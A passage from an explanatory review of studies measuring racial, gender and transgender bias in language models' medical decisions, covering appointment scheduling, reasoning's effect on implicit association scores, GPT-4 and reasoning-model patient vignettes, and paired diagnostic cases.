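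- For gynaecology, breast ultrasound, transvaginal ultrasound and mastectomy, most models favoured the cisgender patient. Grok 3 mini had no significant preference.
- For prostate examinations, most models again favoured the cisgender patient, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was close to even.

GPT-4o explained one gynaecology decision by saying that a cisgender woman matched the clinic's "typical patient demographic". Hirsch and colleagues rightly object that this confuses how common a group is among patients with how urgently one patient needs care. Cisgender women do outnumber transgender men in gynaecology clinics, but here both patients are already waiting for an appointment. Asking for an explanation often narrowed the gap in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in HIV and other infection services. In mental health care, it raised the share of appointments going to transgender patients.

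The objection that the model is forced to choose is weaker for this task than for the word test, because a scheduling program does have to put someone first. If it always breaks ties against transgender men, they will wait longer, even if its preference is slight. Breaking ties by waiting time could be enough to fix this.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer chatbots write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether this lowers scores on the word test. They chose 15 stereotypes from the original study and ran each 50 times with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

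| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude comparison provides the clearest evidence because the researchers changed only the reasoning setting. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so something other than reasoning may have lowered the score. The Llama comparison hardly tests reasoning. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the prompt told it to "think step by step" but also to write only the word pairs, which left it no room to write out any reasoning. Its scores for several stereotypes were identical to three decimal places in both conditions.

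In one of the 15 tests, models label words such as "harmless" and "dangerous" with either a mental illness, such as schizophrenia, or a physical one, such as diabetes. With reasoning, Claude's score for linking mental illness with danger fell from 0.438 to −0.066, and the OpenAI score fell from 0.660 to −0.100.

The averages are low partly because some associations run in the opposite direction. With reasoning, Claude's score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, which means it strongly linked "thin" with negative words. The OpenAI score for age also moved away from zero, rising from 0.467 to 0.752.

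A second experiment used words with no social content. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people write about causing damage and restoring peace. The models linked words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not weaken these links. Plausibly, a reasoning model recognises a sensitive topic and balances its answers, while the underlying association remains. Apsel and Jones allow that the models may have learned to do well on this one task and still be biased in others. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning made choices between two groups more biased, so a low bias score on the word test after reasoning does not guarantee fair decisions.

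### Invented patients with 18 conditions

Medical teachers use short invented cases, called vignettes, to train students. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 vignettes for each of 18 conditions by running each of ten prompts 100 times. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

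GPT-4 exaggerated real differences. It made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people. Where it specified a gender, about 97% of its patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, it wrote about men far more often. So GPT-4's default patient seems to be a man when an illness has no strong link with gender. This fits the suspicion that the coronavirus result in GPT-2 XL came from the phrase "a man", though the two models and tasks are very different.

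Telling GPT-4 to consider the demographics of each disease changed little, while telling it to avoid bias made it generate too many women and Black patients for every disease.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*. They kept the same 18 conditions and the same number of runs, which gave 36,000 vignettes, and specified that the patients were in the United States. Their measure is a group's share of the generated patients minus its published share. If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the true figure was 40%, the result would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets:

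| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The median for Black patients had been +15 in GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For gender, the counts were 10 for o3-mini and 12 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Like GPT-4, both new models generated too many Black patients with sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. They also exaggerated the share of whichever gender has a condition more often.

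Docking and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve matters. It may even have made things worse, although they compared their results with published GPT-4 figures and did not rerun GPT-4. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so the study is only weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

The models might write about the most typical patient every time, which would exaggerate any majority. That could explain the results for gender but not those for high blood pressure. Black people make up about 12% of the US population, so they would be a majority of patients only if their rate were more than seven times everyone else's (0.88 / 0.12 = 7.3), and the actual difference is far smaller. The models seem instead to pick the group with the highest risk. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in a sample of 20 vignettes supports this, as the model justified its choices with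 phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures.

Neither study included transgender or non-binary patients, so the vignettes provide no direct evidence about the findings of the audit by Hafner and colleagues. The vignette method could still be used to check the audit.

### Changing only the patient's identity

A vignette shows whom a model imagines with an illness. It does not show how the model would treat a patient who is already there. For that, researchers use paired cases, in which the symptoms, test results and wording stay the same and only the patient's identity changes. For case k, the effect of identity is

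effect(k) = average answer when the patient is A − average answer when the patient is B

Whatever the two versions share largely cancels out, as in a template probe that compares two groups on one illness. Each version needs many runs to average out random variation in the answers.

Zack and colleagues used 19 teaching cases, each with eight versions (two genders and four racial or ethnic groups), and ran each version 25 times. They left out cases in which the patient's sex should change the diagnosis, such as lower abdominal pain. GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis differed significantly by race or gender in seven of the 19 cases.

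In one case relevant to diagnostic overshadowing, the patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men (average position 7.5 versus 8.6). But the blood clot had an average position of 1.0, so anxiety did not displace the correct diagnosis.

In another case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea first. Here a stereotyped association did lower the correct diagnosis in the ranking.

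GPT-4 also recommended advanced scans 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women.

Not every difference followed a familiar prejudice. GPT-4 was more likely to agree that a patient was exaggerating his pain if he was a white man than if he was a Black man. No group did worse in every case.

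Paired cases can show whether identity changes a decision, but not why. A word such as "genderqueer" could change a diagnosis because it is rare, just as it changes a template score, so the cases need control versions with equally rare descriptions. Identity can also be medically relevant. A transgender woman who takes oestrogen has a higher risk of blood clots, so a doctor could reasonably treat her breathlessness differently from a cisgender man's.

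### Whether association scores predict decisions

Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that word scores predict a model's decisions. They had GPT-4 complete a word test and then make a related decision, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings while the other leads one on management. Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of such a decision would be 73% at a score of 1. The word score also predicted decisions better than a score based on word vectors.

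However, GPT-4 chose the words and made the decision in a single prompt, so its word choices could have influenced the decision. A chatbot that has just paired "wedding" with Julia may assign her the wedding workshop only because that matches the earlier pairing. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions also closely resemble the word lists. GPT-4 was less biased when they asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time.

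Comparing models avoids the problem of the shared prompt. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models with higher word scores for Straattaal also tended to link it more strongly with migrants when they rated it directly (correlation 0.58). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 generally had the strongest associations, so these links persisted in models released in late 2025. However, the ratings don't show whether these associations would affect a model's decisions.

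*SPAGBias* found that links between gender and places influenced GPT-4's decisions in one task but not in another. When GPT-4 advised a city on which facility to build for a mostly male or mostly female community, it cited these links in 94.5% of its reasoning. When it described the typical users of the same kinds of places, it mostly avoided mentioning gender, even for places that one gender does use more.

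The medical evidence gives less support to the idea that word associations predict decisions about patients. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the models mostly linked "transgender" with negative words, yet several of them favoured transgender patients for some appointments and cisgender patients for others. A general negativity score could not have predicted that pattern, although a measure of the more specific link between transgender people and mental illness might have.

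Zack and colleagues tested the same model in both ways. GPT-4 exaggerated who has which illness when it wrote vignettes, so one might expect it to recognise an illness more readily in the groups that have it more often. It did not do so consistently. Reasoning lowered word scores in the experiment by Apsel and Jones, but it did not make the vignettes of Docking and colleagues more accurate. (Those two studies used different models, so this comparison is loose.)

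The mismatch may be partly due to symptoms, which word tests don't include. When Hirsch and colleagues added symptoms to the appointment task, the gaps shrank.

The audit's result for worm infections would be fairly easy to test this way. A researcher could describe a patient with stomach pain and anaemia who has spent a year in a region where worms are common, and ask a chatbot version of Mixtral for a ranked list of diagnoses. The patient would be described as genderqueer in one case, ambidextrous in another, and neither in a third. If worm infections ranked lower only for the genderqueer patient, the association would have affected a medical judgement. Repeating this for many illnesses, with the association scores measured in separate conversations, would show how well those scores predict diagnoses.
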